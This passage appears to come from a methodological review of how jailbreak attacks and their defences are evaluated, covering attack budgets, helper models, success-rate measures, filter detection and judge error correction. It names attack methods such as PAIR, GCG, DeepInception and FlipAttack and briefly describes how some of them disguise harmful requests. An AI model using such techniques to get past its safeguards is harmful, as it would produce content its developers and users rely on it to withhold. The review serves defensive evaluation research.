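A comparison of two attacks is fair only if both have similar budgets, and budgets in published studies can differ enormously. On Vicuna, Chao and colleagues report an average of 34 queries per request for PAIR, in which a helper model revises the prompt, and 256,000 for GCG, which runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each. PAIR succeeded 69% of the time and GCG 80%. The random-search attack appears to need fewer queries than either, with an average of two and a success rate of 89%, but that average excludes the queries used to prepare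 its template and starting point.

Studies can also give the same attack different budgets. Hong and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps, but they list a batch size of 1, while Chao and colleagues used 512. If the setting means the same thing in both programs, their search tried hundreds of candidates per request instead of hundreds of thousands. GCG's average ASR in Hong and colleagues' study was 8.2%, well below the 36.0% that the same models had with no attack. A reader who saw only the attack's name might conclude that the models resisted GCG well.

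If an attacker needs training, its average number of queries per test case depends on how many cases share that training. The trained attacker in *PISmith* used 15,000 queries for training and then ten for each of 1,700 test cases, or 32,000 in total. PAIR needs no training but averaged 43.8 queries per case, or 74,460 in total. With 100 test cases, the totals would have been 16,000 for the trained attacker and 4,380 for PAIR. The trained attacker uses fewer queries than PAIR above about 444 cases, since 15,000 ÷ (43.8 − 10) ≈ 444.

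Giving attackers equal budgets doesn't make them equally strong. Yin and colleagues also trained an attacker with a standard learning method, using the same starting model, training data and 32,000 queries as their own version. It succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 5% of the time, compared with 87% for their own version. A team that tried only the standard method could have followed any reasonable budget rule and still reported that the defence was robust.

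Studies also need to state how many attempts count. ASR@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, while ASR@10 is the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the rate within *k* attempts would be

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

RL-Hammer, an earlier trained attacker, had an ASR@1 of 48% against Meta-SecAlign. If attempts were independent, its ASR@10 would be 99.9%, but the measured value was 70%. The attack succeeds on almost every attempt in some cases and never in others, so extra attempts help less than the independence formula predicts. Researchers therefore have to measure ASR@10 directly. They should also report how many queries each attempt uses, because a search like PAIR may query the target dozens of times before it submits the prompt that counts as one attempt.

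### The attacker's helper model

Researchers don't always count the helper model that writes an attack's prompts among the attacker's resources. When Hong and colleagues tested ABJAttack with different helpers, the attack success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. It was 44% with gpt-4o-mini, their usual helper, so that choice probably affects their other results too.

As a helper, gpt-4o-mini refused to write the prompt for 12% of requests and gpt-5.2 for 14%, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. On the remaining requests, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate with either helper, at 50.0% and 48.8% respectively. Reporting the refusal rate separately from the success rate on the remaining requests shows whether an attack failed because of the target or the helper.

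The helpers also succeeded on different requests. gpt-4o-mini succeeded on 44 and gpt-5.2 on 42, with only 18 in common. An attacker who could pick the best of the four helpers for each request would succeed 88% of the time. Hong and colleagues take this as a reason to record which helper an attack used, which is sensible, but the 88% also reflects four attempts per request. Running the same helper four times might have produced some of the increase, and that comparison is needed to show how much a variety of helpers adds. For comparisons between attacks, the simplest rule is to give them all the same helper, as Yin and colleagues did.

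### The cost of adaptive testing

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and are hard to standardise, because someone has to study each defence, adjust the attack and search again, and the result depends on that person's skill. Chao and colleagues standardised how they evaluate defences but deliberately left attack implementations open, because they expected attacks to differ from one defence to another. Yin and colleagues complain that *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't fully disclose the details and code of its trained attacker, so other teams can't easily repeat that part. A high adaptive ASR is good evidence that a defence is weak, but a low one may only be the result of a weak attack.

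This is a good argument against ranking defences by adaptive ASR alone, but not for omitting adaptive tests. Researchers can report fixed and adaptive results separately. Fixed prompts give every model and defence the same test, so other teams can repeat it and compare results directly. They also give some idea of how defences perform when people copy known attacks, which is where Nasr and colleagues think detectors remain useful. An adaptive result, reported with the attacker's access, knowledge, budget and helper, shows how the defence held up against someone trying to beat it. Averaging the two would hide cases like PromptArmor, which looks moderately useful on one measure and useless on the other.

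Running the fixed tests first also saves money, because a defence that fails against known prompts doesn't need an expensive search to show that it is weak. Of the four defences in the *PISmith* table, only DataFilter did well enough against the fixed template to leave much doubt about how it would do against an adaptive attack.

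## Measuring how well a defence stops attacks

After the runs, a judge labels each output harmful or safe, and every measure of a defence's strength starts from a count of these labels. "Safe" means only that the judge found no harm, so it covers refusals, empty replies and nonsense as well as good answers.

### Absolute and relative reductions

The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = harmful outputs ÷ attempts.

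The same formula gives the clean ASR and the defended ASR. Two measures compare the rates under attack with and without the defence:

defence gain = undefended ASR − defended ASR

relative reduction = defence gain ÷ undefended ASR.

Xu and colleagues call the relative reduction the "defence success rate". This rate and the gain can rank two defences in opposite orders when the defences start from different attack success rates. The first row below shows the output filter that Hong and colleagues ran on six hosted models. The second shows a hypothetical defence that stops every attack on gpt-5.2.

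| Defence | Undefended ASR | Defended ASR | Gain | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter, six hosted models | 26.5% | 2.7% | 23.8 points | 90% |
| Imaginary defence, gpt-5.2 only | 4.7% | 0% | 4.7 points | 100% |

The output filter has five times the gain, but the imaginary defence has the larger relative reduction. Neither measure shows which defence is better, because the two defences were tested differently. The gain cannot exceed the undefended ASR, so a defence tested on a robust model cannot show a large gain.

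A defence can cut an attack's success rate by nearly the same percentage on two models yet stop a much larger share of attacks on one of them. Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal signals, against the PAIR attack. It cut PAIR's success rate by 96% on Mistral-7B and 97% on Llama-3-8B. Without the defence, PAIR succeeded 79.5% of the time on Mistral and 37% on Llama, so its success rate fell by about 76 percentage points on Mistral and 36 on Llama.

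The relative reduction becomes unreliable when few attack attempts succeed without a defence. If only five of 100 succeed, each one that the defence stops adds 20 percentage points to the reduction. If none succeeds, as with the Flip attack on o1-mini, the formula divides by zero. Averaging relative reductions over many attacks also gives an attack that almost never works the same weight as one that nearly always does.

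The simplest solution is to print both success rates, so readers can calculate either measure. A printed gain may still differ slightly from the difference between the two rates. Hong and colleagues give rates of 38.3% and 36.8% for GradSafe, a detector that looks at a model's gradients (signals normally used in training), but a gain of 1.3 points, not 1.5. They calculate the gain only on requests that have a label in both runs. This is the better method because missing labels could otherwise create a gain by themselves.

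### Why detection is not the same as prevention

Developers of filters often report a detection rate instead:

detection rate = attack prompts flagged ÷ attack prompts sent.

A filter's detection rate does not determine the attack success rate (ASR), because the model may refuse a prompt that the filter missed, and a prompt that the filter caught may never have worked. A filter with a detection rate of 90% therefore does not necessarily leave an ASR of 10%.

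Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, provide many examples of both. They took 417 harmful requests, applied ten attacks to seven models, and checked the prompts and outputs with six filters. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of fiction. Against Qwen2.5-7B it had an ASR of 0%, according to their judge, GPT-4. GradSafe missed 85% of these prompts, and PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged all of them. On detection rate, PromptGuard is far better. In terms of harm prevented, the two filters are equal, because there was nothing to prevent. (PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request in the study.)

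A filter can also flag harmless outputs. In the same test, a filter called InjecGuard flagged 73% of Qwen's outputs, although the judge counted none as harmful.

For filters that check both prompts and outputs, Xin and colleagues add a pass rate, the share of attempts that the filter flags at neither stage. This avoids counting an attempt twice when both checks catch it. The pass rate can't exceed the share of prompts that get through the input check, but at least one reported figure does. For PAIR on GPT-4o, the table lists PromptGuard as catching 99% of prompts at the input but passing 29% of attempts overall.

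The pass rate is still not a defended ASR. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the prompt and output both pass the filter and the output is harmful. Xin and colleagues define success this way at the start of their paper, but their main tables give the ASR and the pass rate separately. Those two numbers only set limits on the defended ASR:

highest possible = the smaller of ASR and pass rate

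lowest possible = ASR + pass rate − 100%, or zero if that is negative.

The lower limit comes from assuming that as many passing attempts as possible were harmless. If 98% of outputs are harmful, at most 2% of all attempts can both pass and be harmless.

| Model, attack and filter | ASR without the filter | Pass rate | Possible defended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN, InjecGuard | 98% | 57% | 55–57% |
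| GPT-4-Turbo, CodeChameleon, OpenAI moderation | 54% | 47% | 1–47% |
| Vicuna-7B, CodeChameleon, OpenAI moderation | 12% | 81% | 0–12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepInception, GradSafe | 0% | 85% | 0% |

In the GPT-4-Turbo row, the filter flagged 53% of the outputs, and the judge called 54% harmful. If these were mostly the same outputs, the defended ASR is near 1%. But the totals don't show how many outputs were in both groups, so the filter may have stopped nearly every successful attack or hardly any. Xin and colleagues plot input detection against attack success for one model, Mistral-7B, and could have done so for every model without new runs.

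They conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one filter, so earlier tests on bare models probably overestimated the practical threat. Many companies do run filters, so the point about earlier tests is reasonable. But the detection result is less reassuring than it seems, because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. On Llama-3.1-8B, GradSafe caught none of the CodeChameleon prompts and 97% of those from AdvPrompter, a model trained to write attacks. InjecGuard's input check caught 100% of the CodeChameleon prompts and 17% of AdvPrompter's. OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, was more consistent, catching at least 89% of the prompts from every attack on Llama-3.1-8B. But these attacks targeted the models and not the filters, so the results don't show how well o3 would detect attacks adapted to evade it.

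### Comparing the same request with and without an attack

The change in ASR is the share of outputs made harmful minus the share made safe, so the two success rates alone also don't show how many outputs changed in each direction. For Ministral-8B, whose ASR under attack fell from 55.2% to 24.8%, the published averages over 16 attacks imply roughly the following outcomes for every 100 requests.

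| | Harmful under attack | Safe under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful when asked plainly | 16.3 | 38.9 | 55.2 |
| Safe when asked plainly | 8.7 | 36.1 | 44.8 |
| Total | 25.0 | 75.0 | 100 |

The change is 8.7 − 38.9 = −30.2 points, close to the reported −30.5. Rounding and missing labels probably explain the difference. The attacks created new harmful outputs but eliminated more than four times as many.

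Hong and colleagues give examples in which Ministral failed to carry out the rewritten request. It wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked plainly, but returned an empty reply when CodeAttack presented the same request as a programming task. It also wrote a message to trick someone into revealing personal information, but returned nothing when FlipAttack reversed the words.

A model that answers a plain request may refuse the disguised version even when it understands it. Phi-4, another open model, answered a drug-related request when asked plainly but explicitly refused it when ArtPrompt hid the key word in a picture made of characters. Outputs that change from unsafe to safe under an attack can therefore include genuine refusals, and a study has to read or classify the replies to tell refusals from misunderstandings.

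An attacker also doesn't have to use a jailbreak that lowers their chance of success. Asking Ministral plainly for harmful answers gets them 55.2% of the time. The 24.8% average is the success rate for an attacker who always uses a jailbreak and chooses it at random.

### Defences that make some outputs worse

The same calculation works for a defence:

defence gain = outputs made safe − outputs made harmful.

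The second term is backfire, which here is the share of all outputs that the defence turned from safe to harmful. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, SmoothLLM had a gain of 7.2 points on the open models and backfire of 9.1%, so it must have turned about 16.3% of outputs from harmful to safe. Only 62% of outputs were safe before the defence was applied, and it made about 15% of those harmful.

The defence may not cause all of this backfire. An attack that searches for a prompt may have found a different one when it ran against the defended system, and a safe output could then become harmful because the new prompt happened to work better. Plain requests are a cleaner test because their wording stays the same. On the open models, SmoothLLM still changed the output from safe to harmful for 11.3% of them, which suggests that the defence causes much of the backfire.

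GradSafe's result is more puzzling because it only screens prompts, so it should either block a request or leave the answer alone. Yet in the same study it had backfire of 9.5% under attack and 6.6% on plain requests, even though the models ran with settings meant to give the same answer every time. Hong and colleagues don't explain this. It could come from how the program wraps the model, or from variation between runs. Running the undefended model twice and counting how many labels change would show how much backfire to expect with no defence.

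A defence can change many individual results with little net effect on the ASR. RPO, which adds a specially optimised safety text to the prompt, had a gain of −3.2 points, meaning that the ASR went up. It turned 17.7% of outputs from safe to harmful and about 14.5% from harmful to safe, so nearly a third of the labels changed. It lowered the ASR of two attacks, GPTFUZZER and IFSJ, by 36 points each and raised that of four others by 15 to 26 points.

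The sign of RPO's effect also changes with the judge. The gain was −3.2 points with the main judge, a language model that sees only the output, +0.8 with the HarmBench classifier, and +2.0 with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for the main judge and the refusal rule, so these two give statistically significant results in opposite directions. The refusal rule is the weakest evidence because it measures wording rather than harm, but even without it, the results don't consistently show that RPO made things worse. The set-up may also have affected the results, because Hong and colleagues list a Llama-2 prompt template for RPO and none of their five open models is a Llama 2.

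### Average and worst case

The average attack success rate (ASR) over many attacks is the success rate expected of an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who knows which one works best will succeed more often, sometimes by a large margin.

| Model | Clean ASR | Average over 16 attacks | Highest of the 16 | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 0% | 4.7% | 41.8% | GPTFUZZER |
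| gemini-3-flash | 3% | 9.2% | 36.0% | DRA |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 1% | 11.0% | 68.0% | CodeChameleon |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 71.0% | GPTFUZZER |

In these results from Hong and colleagues, gpt-5.2 has the lowest average but gemini-3-flash has the lowest worst case. On average, claude-sonnet-4 is less than half as vulnerable as Ministral, but the two are nearly equal in the worst case.

The worst case depends on which attacks are included, because adding an attack can raise the highest rate but never lower it. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the four white-box attacks raised it from 90% to 98%. Worst cases from two studies should therefore be compared only if both studies used the same attacks with the same budgets.

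The figure to report for a defence is the highest ASR that any attack achieves against it. Every attack has to be tested on the defended system, because the one that does best on the bare model may not do best there. On hosted models, ABJAttack succeeded 45.2% of the time without a defence and FlipAttack 33.8%. Averaged over five defences, FlipAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 17.7% compared with 15.9% for ABJAttack.

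Even the worst case assumes that the attacker uses one method for every request. An attacker who tries several methods on the same request succeeds if any of them works. The share of requests on which at least one method works is at least as high as the best single attack's ASR, and often much higher, as with ABJAttack's four helper models. Researchers can calculate this share from saved results, but they also need to report how many attempts it allows.

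### Repeated attempts

Attacks that involve chance can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Xu and colleagues measure this variation with a stability score, β, where a lower score means a more stable attack. They generated ten attack prompts for each of 12 harmful questions and looked at how much the results varied.

Their formula defines β as the standard deviation of success rates across questions. The values in their table seem to be something else, namely the spread of the ten yes-or-no results for each question, averaged over the 12 questions. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, that spread is

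√(*p* × (1 − *p*)).

It is 0.50 when half the attempts succeed, 0.40 when two or eight in ten succeed, and zero when all succeed or all fail.

As a result, a poor attack can get a good score. BON, which makes small random changes to a request's text, scored 0.16, making it much more stable by this measure than ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them inside other tasks and scored 0.44. But BON's average ASR over ten models was only 18%, compared with 67% for ReNeLLM, so many of BON's zeros probably mean that it always failed. ReNeLLM scored above zero on all 12 questions, which means it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on each, so an attacker who can retry would much prefer it.

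The success rate for each request, together with ASR@*k*, gives the same information without this ambiguity.

Repeated runs show how far to trust a single result. In the main experiment by Hong and colleagues, GPTFUZZER succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B. In three repeated runs on the same requests, it averaged 93.7% on Qwen and 100% on Llama, reversing which model appeared more vulnerable. All three Llama runs gave exactly 100%, so their spread alone would imply no uncertainty, even though the main result was ten points lower.

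### Transfer and concentration

Whether prompts transfer to other models matters for attackers who can't query the target often, or who copy prompts from the internet. In their transfer test, which had four source models and three targets, Xu and colleagues also calculated a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = ASR on the target model ÷ ASR on the source model.

The ratio has the same weakness as the relative reduction, so the ASR on the target is more useful. DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, has the highest average ratio, 2.62, although its prompts worked on the targets only 11% of the time. LLM-Adaptive has a ratio of 0.46, but its prompts worked 43% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that ratios above 1 arise when the source model is safer than the target. That is plausible, but small denominators alone can produce a high average. DrAttack's ASR on one source, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,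 was 2.5%. Dividing its average ASR on the targets by its average ASR on the four sources gives about 0.44, close to LLM-Adaptive's ratio.

The concentration index shows whether an attack works on many models or only a few. Xu and colleagues adapted it from a measure that economists use for market share. For each model, they divide the attack's ASR by the sum of its ASRs on all models, and then add up the squares of these shares:

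concentration index = Σ (ASR on one model ÷ sum of ASRs on all models)².

The index is 1 if an attack works on only one model and 10 × (1/10)² = 0.10 if it works equally well on all ten. Dividing 1 by the index gives a rough count of the models on which the attack works. LLM-Adaptive has an index of 0.16, which gives a count of about 6. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on six of the ten models and 5% of the time or less on the other four.

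The 13 attacks score between 0.11 and 0.16, a narrow range that looks even narrower because the minimum score is 0.10 rather than zero. The index also does not measure how often an attack works. BON has the same score as LLM-Adaptive but less than a third of its average ASR, and an attack that succeeded 1% of the time on every model would get the best possible score for generality. Listing the ten success rates would take little more space and avoid both problems.

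Xu and colleagues also propose a "depth of disruption", the distance between a model's average internal signals for successful and failed prompts. It may help explain an attack or design a detector, but it needs white-box access and doesn't measure how much harm gets through.

### What a minimal benchmark needs

| Measure | When to include it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ASR | Always | Shows how much harm the model produces without any attack |
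| ASR with and without the defence, for each attack | Always | Gives the gain and the relative reduction |
| Outputs the defence made safe and made harmful | Always | Shows backfire behind a small or positive gain |
| Highest defended ASR | Always | Describes an attacker who knows the best attack |
| ASR@*k* | If attackers can retry | One attempt understates the risk |
| Repeated runs | If the attack, defence or model involves chance | Shows how much results change by themselves |
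| Detection rate | If the defence includes a detector | Helps find out which part failed |
| Transfer rate | If attackers are likely to reuse prompts | Tests copied attacks, not direct ones |
| Transfer ratio, concentration index, depth of disruption | Optional | Useful for studying attacks more than for choosing a defence |

The four measures marked "always" need few runs beyond the ordinary ones if researchers save every output with a fixed number for its request. The main addition is runs with a defence and no attack, which made up 7,500 of the 166,200 outputs in the design by Hong and colleagues. Rerunning the plain requests on all 11 undefended models, to see how many labels change by chance, would add another 1,100 outputs.

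## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A judge's mistakes affect every measure calculated from its labels. Two judges can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may be applying different criteria for success.

### Three questions behind one label

A label of "success" can mean that the model did not refuse, that the output is harmful, or that the output fulfils the original request. If an attacker uses a jailbreak to ask how to break into a neighbour's flat, and four attempts produce four different outputs, the number of successes can depend on which meaning is used.

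| Output | Refused? | Harmful? | Fulfils the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Yes | No | No |
| A warning that burglary is illegal, then working instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A story about a burglar, with no usable detail | No | No | No |
| Tips for shoplifting | No | Yes | No |

A judge that checks only for refusals counts three successes out of four, a judge of harm counts two, and a judge of fulfilment counts one. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 75%, 50% or 25% depending on the judge, even though each applies its own criterion correctly. Fulfilment is the natural test of whether an attacker got what they wanted, but a company that doesn't want its chatbot to produce any harmful text may care more about harm.

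An output can also fulfil a request and be harmless, if the request itself was harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found such requests among the 160 in JailbreakRadar, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering one of its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. JailbreakRadar reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would be little evidence of harm even if its judge identified fulfilled requests perfectly.

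### Four kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least compute searches the output for refusal phrases and counts any output without one as a successful attack. Hong and colleagues used a judge of this kind, only as a secondary check, that searches the whole reply for phrases including "illegal" and "is not". It would count a full set of harmful instructions as safe if they contained "this is not difficult", and it would count nonsense as a success if it contained no listed phrase.

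A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier should answer "yes" only if the output is an unambiguous and more than minimal instance of the harmful behaviour described to it. Classifiers can fail on outputs unlike their training examples. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, whose work Chouldechova and colleagues examine, found that their classifier flagged replies consisting only of a special marker, such as the one that ends a text, and had to filter these out.

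The third kind is a general-purpose model with written instructions. Hong and colleagues' main judge, gpt-4.1-mini, is given the output without the request and marks anything potentially harmful, so it would count the shoplifting tips as a success. Results also depend on which model follows the instructions. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, on four OpenAI models. They found that GPT-5.1, the most capable of the four, identified no successful attacks, and they think it applied an already strict standard even more strictly.

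Human judges can apply any rubric, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Xu and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If 90% of outputs are failures, two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. Three annotators in the *JailMeter* study labelled 100 outputs with a high kappa of 0.86, which shows that they applied the rubric in the same way but doesn't show that the rubric was right.

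### One set of outputs, two success rates

Hong and colleagues re-judged the saved ABJAttack outputs twice with the HarmBench classifier, and the results show how much a judge's input matters. The table covers all four helper models and includes the main judge's results for comparison.

| Helper model | ASR, classifier shown the original request | ASR, classifier shown the attack prompt | ASR, main judge shown only the output |
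|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 18% | 89% | 61% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 94% | 44% |
| gpt-5.2 | 6% | 93% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 83% | 27% |

Whether the classifier is given the original request or the attack prompt makes a difference of 71 to 87 percentage points and also changes the ranking of the helpers. Vicuna ranks first with the original request but third with the attack prompt.

The three judges disagree in a consistent way, roughly as if they were one judge with three levels of strictness. With gpt-4o-mini as helper, the classifier flagged ten outputs when shown the original request, and the main judge flagged all ten of these among its 44. When shown the attack prompt instead, the classifier flagged 43 of those 44, plus 51 others. The results for the other helpers are similar.

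Hong and colleagues had no human labels, so we can't tell which level is closest to the truth. They suggest that the attack prompt may influence the classifier's decision about harm, and that a classifier shown the original request may miss answers to the transformed one. The original request is still the better input for judging whether a response fulfils the request because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an attack can change the wording so much that the new prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted. For example, if the attack prompt presents the request as a programming exercise, harmless code may fulfil the prompt without giving the attacker anything useful.

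The experiment covers one attack on one target model. The gap would probably be smaller for attacks that leave the original request easy to read.

### Eight methods against human labels

Huang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on GPT-4o-mini, removed outputs with refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. An output counted as a success if it matched the intent of the original request and answered it completely. They then compared eight existing evaluation methods with their own, JailMeter.

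A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it counts as failures. Huang and colleagues report sensitivity (as "recall"), precision and accuracy. These figures imply that 73 of the 330 outputs were successes, a human ASR of 22%. They can also be used to calculate each method's specificity and the ASR it would have produced.

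| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar (prompted model) | 99% | 9% | 29% | 92% |
| PastTense (prompted model) | 75% | 68% | 69% | 42% |
| ADC (trained HarmBench classifier) | 85% | 79% | 80% | 35% |
| CodeAttack (prompted model) | 73% | 76% | 75% | 35% |
| HarmBench (prompted model) | 81% | 79% | 80% | 34% |
| StrongREJECT (prompted model) | 26% | 97% | 81% | 8% |
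| I-FSJ (refusal phrases, then the classifier Llama Guard) | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 98% | 97% | 22% |

The eighth existing method, a simple yes-or-no prompt from a study called DAN, also detected none of the successful attacks. StrongREJECT's figures fit a total of 314 outputs, so some outputs probably had no usable score.

On the same outputs, the reported attack success rate (ASR) could range from 0% to 92%, depending on how success was judged. Accuracy hides much of this variation, because a judge that always answered "failure" would be right 78% of the time. Only three of the eight existing methods did better than that, by about three percentage points at most.

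JailMeter splits an output into small pieces and selects those relevant to the original request. Two further steps check whether the selection is relevant and concise, and the process repeats until the selection stops improving. A final step uses only the selected text to decide whether the attack succeeded. The selection leaves out material that the attack added, such as code or a fictional frame, which can mislead a judge.

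JailMeter's lead over the other methods is partly due to the test. Huang and colleagues wrote the criterion for the human labels and designed JailMeter to apply it, while several of the other methods check for harm or policy violations. JailMeter's final step alone, without selecting text first, had an accuracy of 88%, already higher than any of the eight other methods. One round of selection raised it to 91%, and the full process to 97%. JailMeter ran on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the outputs. When it ran on GPT-4o instead, accuracy fell to 91%. The 97% figure needs independent testing on other models' outputs before anyone relies on it.

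Xu and colleagues propose a simpler measure of a judge, the absolute difference between its ASR and the human ASR. This difference is about 13 points for the trained HarmBench classifier, which reports too many successes, and 14 for StrongREJECT, which reports too few, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. It would also be zero for a judge that missed ten successes and counted ten failures as successes. Sensitivity and specificity measure these two kinds of error separately.

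Xu and colleagues also count the tokens that a judge uses. Even an accurate judge can be impractical if it uses too many. JailMeter needs about 24,300 tokens per output, so judging the 166,200 outputs in Hong and colleagues' study would take around 4 billion tokens, more than Shen and colleagues report for the whole of PandaGuard. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to imitate JailMeter. The smaller model uses 2,100 tokens per output and had an accuracy of 95%.

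### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

1. When researchers say that one attack is better or one model safer, they are making a general claim, not just describing the outputs they collected.
2. An ASR is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability of success. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, what the attacker can do, and how the results of several attempts are combined.
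3. Comparing two estimates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are themselves comparable, and if each ASR measures its own probability accurately.
4. Many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions.

It follows that those comparisons are not good evidence about which attack is better or which model is safer.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since few people would care about an attack that worked only on the requests in one paper. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy for the third. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40% survive three years on the old one, nobody can conclude from those figures that the new treatment is better.

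Their main example for the fourth premise is a comparison on Llama 2 13B between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that varies the settings for choosing words. The reported ASRs were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, a total of 392, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG produced one reply. If a request has only a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

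1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The two ASRs therefore measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using the different prompts it produces during its search.

They also sent JailbreakRadar's plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of requests. JailbreakRadar had reported 31% for one plain attempt and 88% for its best attack, which had about 50 attempts. The judges were different, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

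Chouldechova and colleagues present the two conditions in the third premise as sufficient, so the conclusion of a comparison that fails one may still be right. Generation Exploitation could be the better attack, even though 89% against 31% doesn't show it. Their evidence is mainly detailed cases from well-known papers, which are more useful for understanding how comparisons go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

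### Correcting for judge error

Even when two ASRs measure comparable things, the judge may make different errors on each. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two models. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model, and 90% and 70% on the second. The second model looks less safe only because the judge catches more of the successful attacks on it and wrongly counts more of the failed ones as successes. Each difference adds seven points to the measured ASR.

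If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct for its errors. The observed rate consists of real successes that the judge caught and failures that it miscounted:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that both are 0.9, and that a defence lowers the observed ASR from 30% to 12%. The corrected rates are

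without the defence: (0.30 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 25%

with the defence: (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%.

The relative reduction is therefore 90%, not 60%. The defence looked worse than it was because this judge counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. In 1,000 attempts on the defended system, it would count about 120 successes, of which 22 or 23 would be real.

Low rates are very sensitive to errors in the estimated specificity. If the specificity were 88%, the corrected rate with the defence would be zero, and if it were 92%, the rate would be 4.9%. A negative result means that the estimates are wrong or the samples are too small. The correction is also unreliable when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For JailbreakRadar's method, that value is about 0.08, so any error in the observed rate becomes about 12 times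 larger. For I-FSJ's method, it is zero and the formula is undefined.

### When the defence changes the judge's errors

The calculation above uses the same error rates with and without the defence. The rates often differ, though, because a defence changes the kind of text the judge evaluates.

Suppose a judge recognises every plain refusal but only 79% of other failures, which was the specificity of the HarmBench prompt in the *JailMeter* test. If half of the failed attacks on the undefended model end in refusals, the judge's specificity is about 90%. An output filter that replaces suspicious text with a fixed refusal might raise the share of refusals to 95%, which would raise the specificity to about 99%. Almost all of the observed 12% would then be real successes.

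A cautionary system prompt could lower the judge's sensitivity instead. If the model still gives harmful answers but starts them with a warning, a judge that relies on refusal phrases will miss more of them. The table shows how an observed ASR of 12% would be corrected in four hypothetical cases, all with a true rate of 25% without the defence.

| Effect of the defence on outputs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected ASR | Relative reduction |
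|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in style | 90% | 90% | 2.5% | 90% |
| Most failures become fixed refusals | 90% | 99% | 12.4% | 51% |
| Harmful answers gain warnings | 60% | 90% | 4.0% | 84% |
| More replies are off-topic | 90% | 88% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who applied the undefended model's error rates to the output filter would report a 90% reduction when the true figure was 51%.

Judges' error rates also differ between models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, a mistake that was rare on other models. They also cite evidence that judges count some made-up or confused answers as successes, and suggest that attacks with strings of odd characters may produce more such answers. Using the same judge throughout a study therefore doesn't guarantee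 a fair comparison.

### A procedure for judging

1. Write the rubric before looking at the results. It should ask separately about refusal, harm and fulfilment, and explain how to label partial answers and warnings followed by instructions. For attacks over several turns, it should state which turns count. Huang and colleagues label only the last one, so harmful content in an earlier turn doesn't count.

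2. Have people label a sample from every model with every defence, spread across the attacks. They should see the original request but not which defence was running. Hong and colleagues had 86 pairs of model and defence setting, so 50 outputs from each would make 4,300, less than 3% of their total. A random 50 from a well-defended system may include only one or two successes, so it is better to sample separately from the outputs that the judge did and did not flag.

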